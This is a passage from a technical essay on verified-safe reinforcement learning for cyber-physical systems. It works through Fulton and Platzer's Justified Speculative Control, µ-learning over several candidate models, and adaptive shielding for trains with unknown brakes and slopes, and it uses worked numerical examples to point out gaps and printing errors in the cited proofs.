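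     ∪  ?(v = 0);  a := 0 };
   { r′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T }
}*]  r ≥ 0
```

Braking by the follower makes the gap grow faster or shrink more slowly, so a := A stands for braking and a := −B for speeding up. The follower may always brake. It may speed up only if braking T seconds later would still avoid a crash, and it may hold its speed only when it matches the leader's.

This is the stop-sign model with a moving car in place of the sign. The invariant, r ≥ v²/(2A), is the same stopping condition, with the gap between the cars replacing the distance to the sign. Suppose the follower can brake at 5 m/s² and speed up at 2 m/s², decides every half second, and is closing at 10 m/s. The guard then lets it speed up only when the gap is at least 17.35 metres, the same distance as in the stop-sign example.

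The printed formula never resets its clock, c, which should limit the time between decisions to T. If c starts at zero, all motion in the model ends after T seconds in total, so the theorem covers only half a second of driving. The formula also allows c to start far below zero, in which case the follower can speed up for much longer than T and hit the leader, so the formula is false. Adding c := 0 before the motion fixes both problems. The omission is probably a printing error, since the stop-sign program on Fulton and Platzer's slides resets its clock, as does the cruise-control model that Teuber and colleagues use.

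### What the car learned

Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, u) for every state s and action u, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes u in s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, which brings a reward R and a new state s′, the agent adjusts the entry:

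Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + η [R + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)]

The maximum is over the actions u′ available next, γ is the discount factor, and η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The simulation divided positions and speeds into discrete steps because a table needs finitely many entries.

After training, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those where even full braking would not prevent a crash. The follower could crash, brake so much that it lost the leader ("fell behind"), or follow steadily, which was the aim.

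| Training steps | JSC: crashed | JSC: fell behind | JSC: steady | Ordinary Q-learning: crashed | Ordinary: fell behind | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts no crashes when the model is accurate, so the absence of crashes confirms that the monitors worked in the simulation. It is not evidence of learning, because an agent that picked allowed actions at random should not have crashed either.

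The constrained agent drove poorly. After the longest training, it followed steadily from only 473 starting states (3.7%) and lost the leader from the other 12,375. The model permits this because a follower that always brakes never hits anything. In Fulton and Platzer's table, JSC fell behind more than five times as often as ordinary Q-learning, although their text says it produced "significantly fewer fall-behind states." They are correct that it followed steadily more often.

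They take the results as a sign that JSC learns more efficiently. The constrained agent had more steady runs after 1,000 steps than the ordinary one had after 100,000, which supports this view. Platzer's plausible explanation is that a monitor identifies a dangerous action immediately, whereas an ordinary agent has to crash and then work out which of its earlier actions caused the crash.

However, much of JSC's advantage comes from avoiding crashes. Among the runs without a crash, 3.7% were steady for JSC and 3.1% for ordinary Q-learning after the longest training. After 10,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning was ahead, by 4.0% to 2.4%. Ordinary Q-learning was also a weak baseline. A hundred times as much training reduced its crashes by only about 1%, so it had hardly learned the task. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary and leave better learning algorithms to future work.

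### After a mismatch

In a second experiment, an error reduced the gap between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. The model did not allow for this error, so the theorem no longer applied. The policies learned with JSC now crashed from only 3, 7 and 5 starting states after the three lengths of training, while those learned with ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

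The few crashes show that the model monitor can detect an error too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the follower is 11 metres behind the leader, closing at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres of that gap to match the leader's speed, so it is safe. An error then cuts the gap to 9 metres. The monitor detects the mismatch at the next check, but even if the follower immediately brakes fully, it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 3 metres per second.

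While it brakes, every change fits the model again. The model monitor is true and the agent is back to choosing among "allowed" actions, yet it is about to crash. The proof applies only if every change since the start has fit the model, or if the agent starts afresh from a state in which r ≥ v²/(2A). Here r is 9 metres and v²/(2A) is 10, so this state doesn't qualify as a fresh start. After a mismatch, then, a true model monitor does not show that the guarantee holds again, and the software would also have to check the starting condition.

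Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor checks whether any deviation up to a stated limit could take the machine outside the invariant before the next decision. If so, a proved fail-safe action, such as braking, replaces the proposed one. A follower that allowed for a two-metre error would have started to brake earlier, although errors during the braking would require still more room. JSC has no such monitor, and Fulton and Platzer say in a footnote to *Safe AI for CPS* that safety guarantees do not hold under a mismatch unless the deviations are bounded.

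After a mismatch, Mitsch and Platzer's design switches to the fail-safe action, while JSC lets the agent choose freely. Free choice can help when the model is wrong about which actions are safe. On ice, for example, full braking might send the car into a skid. But when the following car is suddenly two metres too close, braking is almost certainly right. The agent is also poorly prepared to choose, because its estimates of the normally forbidden actions rest on the little experience it gained during earlier mismatches.

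Fulton and Platzer tried a variant called JSCQ, which replaces the yes-or-no model monitor with a measure of the distance between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. If the model predicts that a car will be at 5.25 metres and the sensors place it at 3.25, the error is 2. During a mismatch, the agent is rewarded for making this error small, so it learns to return to conditions that the model covers. The table shows how crashes changed as errors became more frequent.

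| Rate of position errors | Crashes with JSC | Crashes with JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

(The last figure is 34 in the paper but 24 in the slides of the talk.) Fulton and Platzer conclude that JSCQ gains an advantage as the errors increase. The crash counts support this conclusion but are too small to establish it. If each starting state had an independent, small chance of a crash, two equally good policies with about this many crashes would typically differ by about 9 crashes, and the largest difference here is 7. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the counts vary.

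The reward also does not measure safety. A follower can match the model's predictions perfectly while it is too close to stop, as in the example of the 9-metre gap. Platzer describes recovery as an experimental observation and leaves open what could prove safety outside the model.

Later results suggest that JSC performs worse with a persistent error than with an occasional one. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer multiplied the relative acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed constant during each training episode. Over 1,000 episodes, JSC had 204 crashes, while their newer method, which keeps several candidate models, had none.

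### A leader that brakes

The most serious limitation of the cruise-control model is that it works only if the lead car never changes speed. This is because the follower's controller sets the relative acceleration, which depends on both cars. Teuber and colleagues explicitly assume that the lead car drives at a constant velocity in their version of the problem.

With the same numbers as before, if both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, v is zero and the guard allows the follower to speed up whenever the gap is at least 35 centimetres. This is safe if the leader never brakes. But if the leader brakes at 5 m/s² just after the follower has made a decision, the gap shrinks by at least 62 centimetres in the next half second, so cars that were 35 centimetres apart collide before the model monitor runs.

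A larger gap would give the monitor time to detect the change, but full braking, which the model treats as always safe, would then do less than the model predicts. In the model, full braking produces a relative acceleration of 5 m/s², but it produces none when the leader brakes equally hard. A follower that keeps its speed for half a second before braking as hard as the leader needs a gap of at least 10 metres to avoid a crash.

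Engineers can fix this by giving the leader its own acceleration in the model, with a limit on how hard it can brake. The equations remain simple enough for a proof. However, the follower must always keep a longer distance, even though the leader is usually not braking, and someone has to justify the braking limit for every car the follower might meet.

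## An uncertain car: learning when any of several models may be true

Justified Speculative Control offers no guarantee when its one model is wrong. Fulton and colleagues later judged that rewarding the agent for returning to situations the model describes seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but called this "not a particularly principled approach". In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer start with several models instead. An engineer may not know whether a car will meet wet or dry roads, but can often list the possibilities and prove a controller safe for each one. The agent then takes only actions that are safe in every model still on the list, and it drops a model when the car's motion contradicts it. They call the method model update learning, or µ-learning.

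### Changing a model together with its proof

A proof about one model does not carry over to another, so every model on the list needs its own proof. To avoid writing them all by hand, Fulton and Platzer distinguish a model's equations of motion from its control rules. The equations are usually an assumption about the world, while the control rules, such as the guard on acceleration, follow from the equations and the safety property. When the equations change, a program can therefore derive new control rules and adjust the proof to match.

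A verification-preserving model update is a change of this kind. It takes a dL formula φ and a script that proves φ in KeYmaera X, and it produces a new formula ψ and a script that proves ψ. The formal definition has no other requirements, so an update that always returned some trivial theorem would qualify. Fulton and Platzer's explanation adds the requirement that the new model keep the old one's safety property, but neither the definition nor the explanation requires the new equations to be true.

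Their library contains five updates:

- Automatic Parameter Instantiation replaces symbols with measured numbers, in the model and in the proof script. The stop-sign theorem holds for every positive braking rate b, so this update can turn it into one proved model with b = 3 and another with b = 5.
- Replace Worst-Case Bounds with Approximations makes an overcautious model less so. It puts the first terms of a series in place of a worst-case bound, and adds a step to the proof to show that the approximation really is a bound.
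- Add Disturbance Term puts a bounded disturbance, like the one in *Safe AI for CPS*, into the equations of motion and enlarges the safety margins to match. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to d, the stopping distance grows from v²/(2B) to v²/(2(B − d)). At 10 m/s, with B = 5 and d = 1, it grows from 10 metres to 12.5.
- An update without a name makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle. The new controller has to keep the robot away from the whole circle, and the new proof first establishes that the obstacle stays on it. (The printed equations, x′ = −y and y′ = −x, actually describe a hyperbola. For a circle, the second should be y′ = x.)
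- Learn Linear Dynamics needs no earlier model. From recorded data and a safety property, it searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit the data, then derives a controller and a proof. It works only for equations with fairly simple solutions.

The proof is only as reliable as the data, especially in the last case, because equations that fit every recorded drive may not fit the next one.

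Designers can apply updates while the machine is running, but Fulton and Platzer consider it easiest to apply them beforehand, because computing new models and proofs takes time. The car then starts with a complete list of models.

### The learning loop with a list of models

Each model on the list has its own controller monitor and model monitor. At every step, the software drops every model whose model monitor rejects the latest change of state. It then collects the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models, and the learning algorithm chooses among these as in the 2018 method.

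The car at the stop sign has an acceleration of A = 2 m/s², makes a decision every half second, and has brakes that slow it at either 3 or 5 m/s². The agent can compare the two models only if "brake" is the same command in both, so the braking rate is now in the equations of motion instead of the controller. At 10 m/s, the two models compare as follows.

| | Braking rate 3 | Braking rate 5 |
|---|---|---|
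| Distance to the sign needed before accelerating | 25.4 m | 17.35 m |
| Speed after half a second of braking | 8.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| Speed after half a second of accelerating | 11 m/s | 11 m/s |

Suppose the true braking rate is 5 m/s² and the car is 20 metres from the sign. A driver who knew this rate could safely accelerate, but the agent has to brake because accelerating is unsafe in one of its models. Half a second later, the car has slowed by 2.5 m/s. With a rate of 3 m/s², it could have slowed by only 1.5 m/s, so the agent rules that model out.

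The car is now 15.6 metres from the sign at 7.5 m/s. The remaining model requires a distance of at least 11.2 metres for the car to accelerate, so the agent may accelerate. The discarded model would have required 16.0 metres and kept the car braking.

If the true braking rate had been 3, the agent would never have relied on stronger brakes than the car had. The car would have slowed only to 8.5 m/s, and the agent would have dropped the other model. The car would then have been 15.4 metres from the sign and needed 12.0 metres to stop.

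After one step the two predictions differ by 1 m/s, which a speed sensor can easily detect. Candidates of 4.9 and 5 would differ by only 0.05 m/s, so the agent would need more steps or better sensors to tell them apart.

### The safety theorem

By the main theorem, every state the agent reaches is safe if one model on the list, m\*, is accurate and has a proof. Fulton and Platzer prove this by induction, showing that at each step the current state is safe and m\* is still on the list.

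As long as m\* is on the list, every action has to pass m\*'s controller monitor, so the new state is safe for the same reason as with a single model, even if the agent does not know which model is true. Since m\* is accurate, the motion satisfies its model monitor, so the agent keeps m\* on the list.

The induction also requires the car to start in a safe state. Nobody knows which model is true, so in practice the car has to satisfy the starting conditions of all of them. At 10 m/s, a car with a braking rate of 5 has to start at least 10 metres from the sign, and one with a rate of 3 has to start at least 16.7 metres from it. The printed definitions omit this requirement, although the proof depends on it.

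They do require that in every state at least one action be safe in all the remaining models. At the stop sign, braking meets this requirement. But a robot might have one model in which only steering left avoids an obstacle and another in which only steering right does, leaving it with no permitted action. A longer list of models is more likely to include the correct one, but it leaves the agent fewer permitted actions.

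False alarms matter more here than in the 2018 method. If noise makes the model monitor of m\* fail even once, the agent permanently discards the true model.

### Choosing actions that rule out models

In the stop-sign example, both models predict the same motion when the car accelerates, so an agent that only accelerates reaches the 25.4-metre mark without learning anything about its brakes. The basic algorithm leaves it to chance whether the agent tries braking before then.

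In Fulton and Platzer's active variant, the agent experiments deliberately. Each model gets a function that predicts the next state, and the software looks for an action that is safe in all the remaining models but for which their predictions differ. With a set probability, called the elimination rate, the agent must take such an action. For example, a car 60 metres from the sign might brake for half a second to find out which brakes it has. It loses a little time, but if its brakes turn out to be good, it can then keep accelerating for longer.

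A second theorem gives a condition under which the experiments succeed. If every state offers an action that is safe in all the models and distinguishes a false model m from m\*, the probability that the agent has dropped m approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. Suppose k false models remain and each step removes at least one of them with probability e. The chance that any survive n steps is then at most

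Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j steps out of n. For a single false model and e = 0.1, this comes to about 0.5% after 50 steps, or 25 seconds of driving. (The printed proof omits the factor C(n, j), but the sum goes to zero either way.)

"Every state" is a strong condition. For example, a stopped car learns nothing by braking. Fulton and Platzer also give a small counterexample, citing Fulton's doctoral thesis, in which a successful experiment prevents a better one. The agent can set a quantity x to 1 or 0 at the start, but only to 0 afterwards. The three candidate laws are that x stays constant, grows by 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to its own value.

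Suppose the agent first sets x to 0, and x does not change. That rules out growth by 5 per second. But x would stay at 0 under both of the other laws, so the agent can't tell them apart, and it can no longer set x to 1. If it had started with 1, it could have told all three laws apart a moment later.

A failure of this kind makes the agent more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe, because the agent keeps obeying a model it could have dropped.

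### Two simulated tests

The cruise-control experiment is the one in which Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes and µ-learning never did. With the unknown factor p, the equations of motion were:

r′ = v, v′ = p·a

With p = 0.6, a car set to brake at 5 m/s² slows at only 3 m/s². Each episode had its own random p and lasted at most 100 steps. Fulton and Platzer built the candidate models with two of their updates, one to put p into the equations and one to fill in its possible values. µ-learning avoided the crashes and collected much more reward.

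The older method was at a severe disadvantage because its single model assumed p = 1. Whenever p had another value, almost every attempt to brake or speed up contradicted the model and left the agent free to do anything. The task was easy for µ-learning because, without sensor noise, a single step of braking or speeding up is in principle enough to reveal p. Fulton and Platzer also say they designed the experiments for a list that contains the one true model. The absence of crashes therefore confirms that the software met the theorem's guarantee, but it is not evidence that engineers can draw up such a list for a real car.

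A more informative baseline would have been an agent that uses a single proved model and always assumes the weakest brakes. That agent should not have crashed either, and the difference in reward would have shown how much an agent gains by dropping models. Fulton and Platzer report no such comparison.

In their other test, a car first had to cross an intersection with another car in it, then avoid a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian would either keep walking along the sidewalk or step into the crosswalk at some point. Until observations rule out one of these models, the car has to be ready for both.

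This test needed one change to the algorithm, which was to have the car restore the full list of models between tasks. The guarantee still holds as long as every state in which a task can end is a safe starting state for any task that may follow. Fulton and Platzer take the test to show that µ-learning extends to sequences of tasks, but they report no crash counts or rewards for it. Neither model covers a pedestrian who turns round halfway across.

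### When no model on the list is true

The method's main weakness is that all of its models may be wrong, as in the case of the wayward pedestrian. Suppose the car's true braking rate is 4, and the agent again brakes from 10 m/s at 20 metres from the sign. The car slows to 8 m/s. One model predicted 8.5 and the other 7.5, so the agent drops both.

The printed algorithm then collects the actions that are safe in every remaining model. No models remain, so every action passes this test, and the agent may accelerate. The car is 15.5 metres from the sign and can still stop in time after accelerating for half a second. After a full second, it is 6.5 metres away at 10 m/s and needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it runs past the sign by 6 metres.

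This result is perverse because the brakes were better than one of the models assumed, so the agent would have stopped in time if it had kept obeying that model's guard. The result is also worse than in Justified Speculative Control, which rechecks its one model at every step and restores the limits as soon as the motion fits again. In µ-learning, the list stays empty until the task ends.

The same thing can happen when every possibility is on the list but the world switches between them. The car in the earlier example braked at 5 on a dry road, dropped the other model and was then 15.6 metres from the sign at 7.5 m/s. It accelerates for half a second, as the remaining model allows, and is then 11.6 metres away at 8.5 m/s. If the road is wet from there on and the car can brake at only 3, it needs 12.0 metres to stop and crosses the line. The theorem does not apply, because neither model was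 true for the whole journey.

Fulton and Platzer discuss the empty list in *Safe AI for CPS* and suggest two ways to relax the assumption behind the theorem. One is to lengthen the list in advance by applying every update to every model, then repeating this on the results for a fixed number of rounds. The true model then need not be on the original list, as long as some chain of updates leads to it. But the number of candidates grows quickly. Four of the five updates start from an existing model, and even if each produced only one new model each time, three rounds would add up to 84 candidates for every original. Each candidate would restrict what the car may do until the car had ruled it out.

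Their other suggestion is that, once the list is empty, the agent could look for any model that fits what it has seen, proved or not, and use it as a last resort. This might produce sensible behaviour, but it gives up the guarantee. Neither their pseudocode for µ-learning in that paper nor the later version includes this step.

The slides of the talk are more optimistic. In them, Platzer answers the question "When off-model?" simply with model updates. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, he concedes that if all the assumptions are completely wrong, "no amount of analysis will make the system safe". In his account, the method requires that the models are not all wrong.

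Fulton and colleagues proposed building a corrected model after a mismatch. In exploratory tests, they found that an agent that knew only which actions it had, and learned their effects itself, arrived at far better limits on its actions than those its designers had assumed. But it had to act to learn those effects, and until then, there was no accurate model for a proof to use.

A programmer could at least make the agent brake whenever the list is empty, much as Mitsch and Platzer's monitors fall back on a fail-safe action. With a true rate of 4, the car in the example would then stop 7.5 metres before the sign. With a true rate of 2, it would not stop in time, because it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s and had only 20 when it began to brake.

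A catch-all model in which the brakes can slow the car at any rate from 3 upwards would be accurate for a rate of 3, 4 or 5, and for a road where the rate changes from one to another. But the agent may do only what all the remaining models allow, and no observation on such roads would ever rule out the catch-all. At 10 m/s, the car would always have to be at least 25.4 metres from the sign before it could accelerate, however good its brakes turned out to be. To benefit from experience, the agent would have to narrow the catch-all's range of rates as it drives.

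## A train with unknown brakes and slopes: estimating the model while driving

An agent can narrow the range of possible models while driving by keeping bounds on the unknown quantities and tightening them as measurements arrive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, including Platzer, 2025) turns this idea into a method called adaptive shielding. An engineer proves one theorem that contains the bounds as symbols, so it covers every model within them. As the bounds tighten, the shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, intervenes less often. Unlike µ-learning, the method needs no finite list of models and tolerates noisy sensors, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

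### Unknown brakes

A train has to stop before a given point on the track. The agent commands an acceleration u between −B, which is full braking, and A. The actual acceleration is

θu + φ

where θ and φ are fixed but unknown. If θ is 0.8, the train delivers four-fifths of the commanded acceleration. If φ is 0.2 m/s², something such as a steady downhill slope pushes the train forwards all the time. The shield stores a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Full braking then slows the train at a rate of at least

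(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose B is 1 m/s². With θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.2, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 0.6) = 333 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.9 m/s² and the distance falls to 222 metres. The train can then safely start braking 111 metres later with the same brakes.

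To estimate θ, the software measures the accelerations under two different commands and subtracts one from the other. Since φ is the same in both, it cancels. For example, if commands of −0.5 and 0.5 produce accelerations of −0.4 and 0.6, then θ is 1 and φ is 0.1, apart from measurement errors.

The guard is the one from the stop sign example, and it uses the greatest possible acceleration until the next decision and the guaranteed braking rate after it. The proof's one new requirement is that tighter bounds never make a state that satisfies the invariant violate it. This holds here because tighter bounds only raise the guaranteed braking rate.

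The printed guard contains a mistake that affects gentle braking. It multiplies u by the upper bound on θ to get the greatest possible acceleration. This is correct when u is positive, but when the train brakes, u is negative and the lower bound gives the greatest acceleration. Suppose θ may lie between 0.8 and 1.2, φ is at most 0.2, and the train makes a decision every second. At 20 m/s and 340 metres from the stopping point, the guard allows u = −0.5. If θ is really 0.8 and φ is 0.2, a second later the train has 320 metres left and needs 327 to stop. Using whichever bound on θ gives the larger acceleration would fix this. The computer-checked proofs that Feng and colleagues list are for their experiments, which do not include this example.

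### An unknown slope

A constant φ cannot describe a hilly track, so Feng and colleagues also allow an unknown function f(x), the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. Measurements of the track behind the train reveal nothing about the track ahead without a further assumption. They assume that f never exceeds a limit F and never changes by more than k per metre. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous.)

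One of their experiments uses B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025 m/s² per metre. For a train at 30 m/s, the shield can bound the stopping distance in three steps:

1. Even on the worst slope, full braking slows the train at 4 − 3 = 1 m/s², so it stops within 450 metres.
2. Suppose measurements show that f is at most 0.5 at the train's position. Over 450 metres it can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125, so it stays at or below 1.625 until the train stops.
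3. Full braking therefore slows the train by at least 4 − 1.625 = 2.375 m/s², and it stops within 190 metres.

Knowing the slope at one spot cuts the distance by more than half. This knowledge becomes less useful as the train moves, because at 30 m/s the bound on f loosens by 0.075 m/s² every second. The model includes this loosening as one more differential equation, y′ = kv, where y is the bound, so the bound stays valid between measurements.

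### Spending a safety budget

Feng and colleagues assume that the sensor's errors follow a known distribution, usually a normal one with standard deviation σ. Normal errors have no upper limit, so any bound computed from them has some chance ε of being false. Suppose the train has measured the slope's effect as ω₁, ω₂ and so on, at positions x₁, x₂ and so on. With weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1, the software computes this upper bound on f at the current position x:

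Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²)

The term k|x − xᵢ| allows for changes in the slope since each measurement, and the last term allows for sensor errors. The factor z depends on ε and is about 5.6 when ε is 10⁻⁸.

Averaging many measurements shrinks the last term, but it also brings in measurements from farther away. In one experiment, the sensor is poor (σ = 1 m/s²) and the slope changes very slowly (k = 0.00001). A single measurement needs a margin of 5.6 m/s², which makes it useless because f is already known to be at most 2.5. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces the margin to 0.56. In another experiment, σ is only 0.001 and k is 0.002. A single measurement needs a margin of 0.006, but one taken 30 metres back adds 0.06 for the change in slope, so it is best to use only the latest measurement.

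For each new bound, the software subtracts ε, the bound's chance of being false, from a fixed safety budget. The chance that at least one bound is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ allows ten bounds at 10⁻⁸ each. Once the budget has run out, the software makes no new statistical estimates, but the shield continues to protect the train.

A separate rule, the inference policy, decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. The agent can learn this rule by trial and error, because a bad choice only wastes budget. However, the rule must make its choices without access to the measured values, since it could otherwise select favourable ones. Suppose there are 20 independent upper bounds on the same quantity, each with a 5% chance of being false. An agent that always uses the lowest has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 64%, of relying on a false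 bound.

The inference policy may use the number and locations of the measurements. The software uses each measurement in at most one control step, because the train's later movements may reveal something about the measured value.

### The guarantee

Theorem 4.4 in the paper says that, with a safety budget of ε, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds however long the run lasts and whatever the agent proposes. The environment has to meet three conditions:

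- The unknown quantities have true values that satisfy the stated assumptions, such as the limits F and k, and that stay the same throughout the run.
- After every action that the shield allows, the machine moves in a way that the model allows for those true values.
- The measurement errors are independent and follow the stated distribution.

The run must also start in a state that satisfies the invariant, with true bounds. The proof is then an induction like the one for Justified Speculative Control, with an added step showing that updating the bounds preserves the invariant unless a new bound is false. The budget limits the probability of a false bound. So ε covers only false bounds caused by unlucky sensor readings, not the chance that the model itself is wrong.

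If the agent trains in many episodes, each on a different track, every episode gets its own budget and the risks add up. Over 10,000 episodes with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each, the total risk of a crash is at most one in a thousand.

### Four simulated tests

Feng and colleagues compared three agents, all trained with the same neural-network learning algorithm. One had no shield, one had a fixed shield whose bounds never tightened, and one had the adaptive shield. They trained each agent three times in each setting.

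In the first test, "Sisyphean Train", a train starts 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s and must stop within the last 100 metres. The agent learns on a single hill. In "Versatile Train", every episode has a different track, and the agent also learns an inference policy.

In "Crossing the River", a robot must find a two-metre-wide bridge at night. It can measure the bridge's position only with its lamp on and from within five metres. Here that unknown position is part of the safety property, because the robot is safe at the river's edge only if it is on the bridge.

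In the last test, "Revisiting ACAS X", an aircraft will meet another in 40 seconds and needs enough vertical distance from it. The other aircraft may be following the rules of a collision avoidance system, or may do anything within its physical limits.

The table shows the average return (the total reward per episode) and the average number of crashes per agent. No agent with either kind of shield crashed.

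| Test | No shield: return | No shield: crashes in training / afterwards | Fixed shield: return | Adaptive shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 111 / 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Versatile Train, changeable slope, good sensor | 10.0 | 103 / 0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Versatile Train, steady slope, poor sensor | 9.5 | 94 / 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 326 / 0.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
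| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 987 / 25 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

On the single hill, the adaptive shield recovered about half of the return lost with the fixed shield. In the other tests it recovered at least three-quarters, and at the river it did slightly better than no shield. With the fixed shield, the robot never crossed the river because it could not narrow down where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge.

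The trains' gains depend on how loose the starting limits were. An F of 3 m/s² means a slope of about 18 degrees, far steeper than on an ordinary railway. A fixed shield with a realistic limit would have done better. A railway company could also probably give the train a map of the slopes.

The Sisyphean train also shows that the choice of statistical method matters. Its sensor errors were spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and the software used a general inequality to bound their average. The return was 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality and 5.4 with Chebyshev's, which requires a far larger margin at such small probabilities and did no better than the fixed shield. Because the error never exceeds 0.3, adding 0.3 to a measurement gives an upper bound that is certain to hold where the train took it. After allowing for changes in the slope, the software could have used the lowest of these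 bounds without using any of its probability budget.

For the versatile train, Feng and colleagues compared the learned inference policy with two fixed policies, one that averaged the available measurements at every step and one that did so every 20 steps. The learned policy scored 9.1 with both the good sensor and the poor one. Averaging at every step scored 9.6 with the good sensor but only 6.4 with the poor one, while averaging every 20 steps scored 8.5 with the good sensor and 8.7 with the poor one. Learning therefore produced a good policy for both sensors, though not the best one for the good sensor.

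The aircraft test applies the budget to yes-or-no evidence. Two checks, a radio call and an analysis of the flight path, each have a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting that the other aircraft follows the rules. The budget is one in 10 million (10⁻⁷), so one favourable report is not enough. If the checks fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in 100 million, which is within the budget, so after two favourable reports the aircraft can make a gentler manoeuvre. If a single fault could make both checks wrong, the true risk might be close to one in 10,000.

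Feng and colleagues also varied the budget. With a budget of 0.1 per episode and the poor sensor, the versatile train crashed 124 times on average in training. This is within the theorem's limit, since training had at least 4,000 episodes and so allowed at least 400 expected crashes. With budgets of 10⁻⁵ and below, there were no crashes. These runs are more informative about the budget than the main results, where the allowed risk was so small that no crashes were expected.

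The tests required 32 proofs in KeYmaera X, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. The shield took up less than 15% of the training time.

### Learning the motion with Gaussian processes

An engineer may not know the form of the equations. In that case, researchers often model the unknown part of the motion with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements, it predicts the function's value at any other point, together with a standard deviation that is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The kernel, a formula chosen in advance, specifies how smooth the function is assumed to be.

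In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used statistical models of this kind to improve a policy while certifying that the system remained stable. They called their results a first step towards algorithms for real-world problems.

A recent successor, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), is closer to adaptive shielding. It gives the agent a simple backup controller and a region that the machine never leaves under this controller. For each action, the shield predicts where the machine could go if the backup controller took over afterwards. It allows the action only if the whole predicted range stays safe and ends inside the region. Each step has a small permitted chance of failure, and these chances add up over the run, much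 as they do in a safety budget.

In ten simulated tasks, this shield prevented all violations by the end of training, but some occurred early on, when the Gaussian process had too little data to be reliable. In the hardest task, a hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that somebody can supply the backup controller and its safe region, which requires knowing a lot about a machine whose motion is treated as unknown.

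Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of possible motions from a Gaussian process and accept a policy only if it is safe in every one of them. This is the rule of µ-learning applied to random samples. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. "Safe" means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit, so an individual run can still crash. They tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car, where it kept the cost within the limit and improved on the starting policy. This test used a set of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the proof does not cover it.

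Feng and colleagues object that guarantees from Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". Research on a related problem, tuning a controller's settings by trial and error without ever trying a dangerous one, supports their objection. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that such guarantees need an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, a number that measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel. They know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and setting it too low led to significant safety violations in their simulations. They warn in the fuller version of their work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), that with a very high limit the algorithm may get stuck, because no new setting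 counts as safe enough to try.

Vignola and colleagues assume they know such a limit. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate it from data, with statistical guarantees, and have tested their method on a real inverted pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a limit on how fast the function can change and a limit on the measurement errors. The limit on how fast the function can change is the same kind of assumption as k in the train model. It can also be wrong, but an engineer can compare it with a survey of the track, which is much harder to do with a norm.

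### What the engineer still has to know

Adaptive shielding replaces exact values with bounds, but the engineer still has to supply the form of the equations, the distribution of the sensor errors and limits such as F and k. If the brakes respond with a delay, for example, no values of θ and φ describe the train correctly. Averaging also can't correct a sensor that always reads 0.1 m/s² too low.

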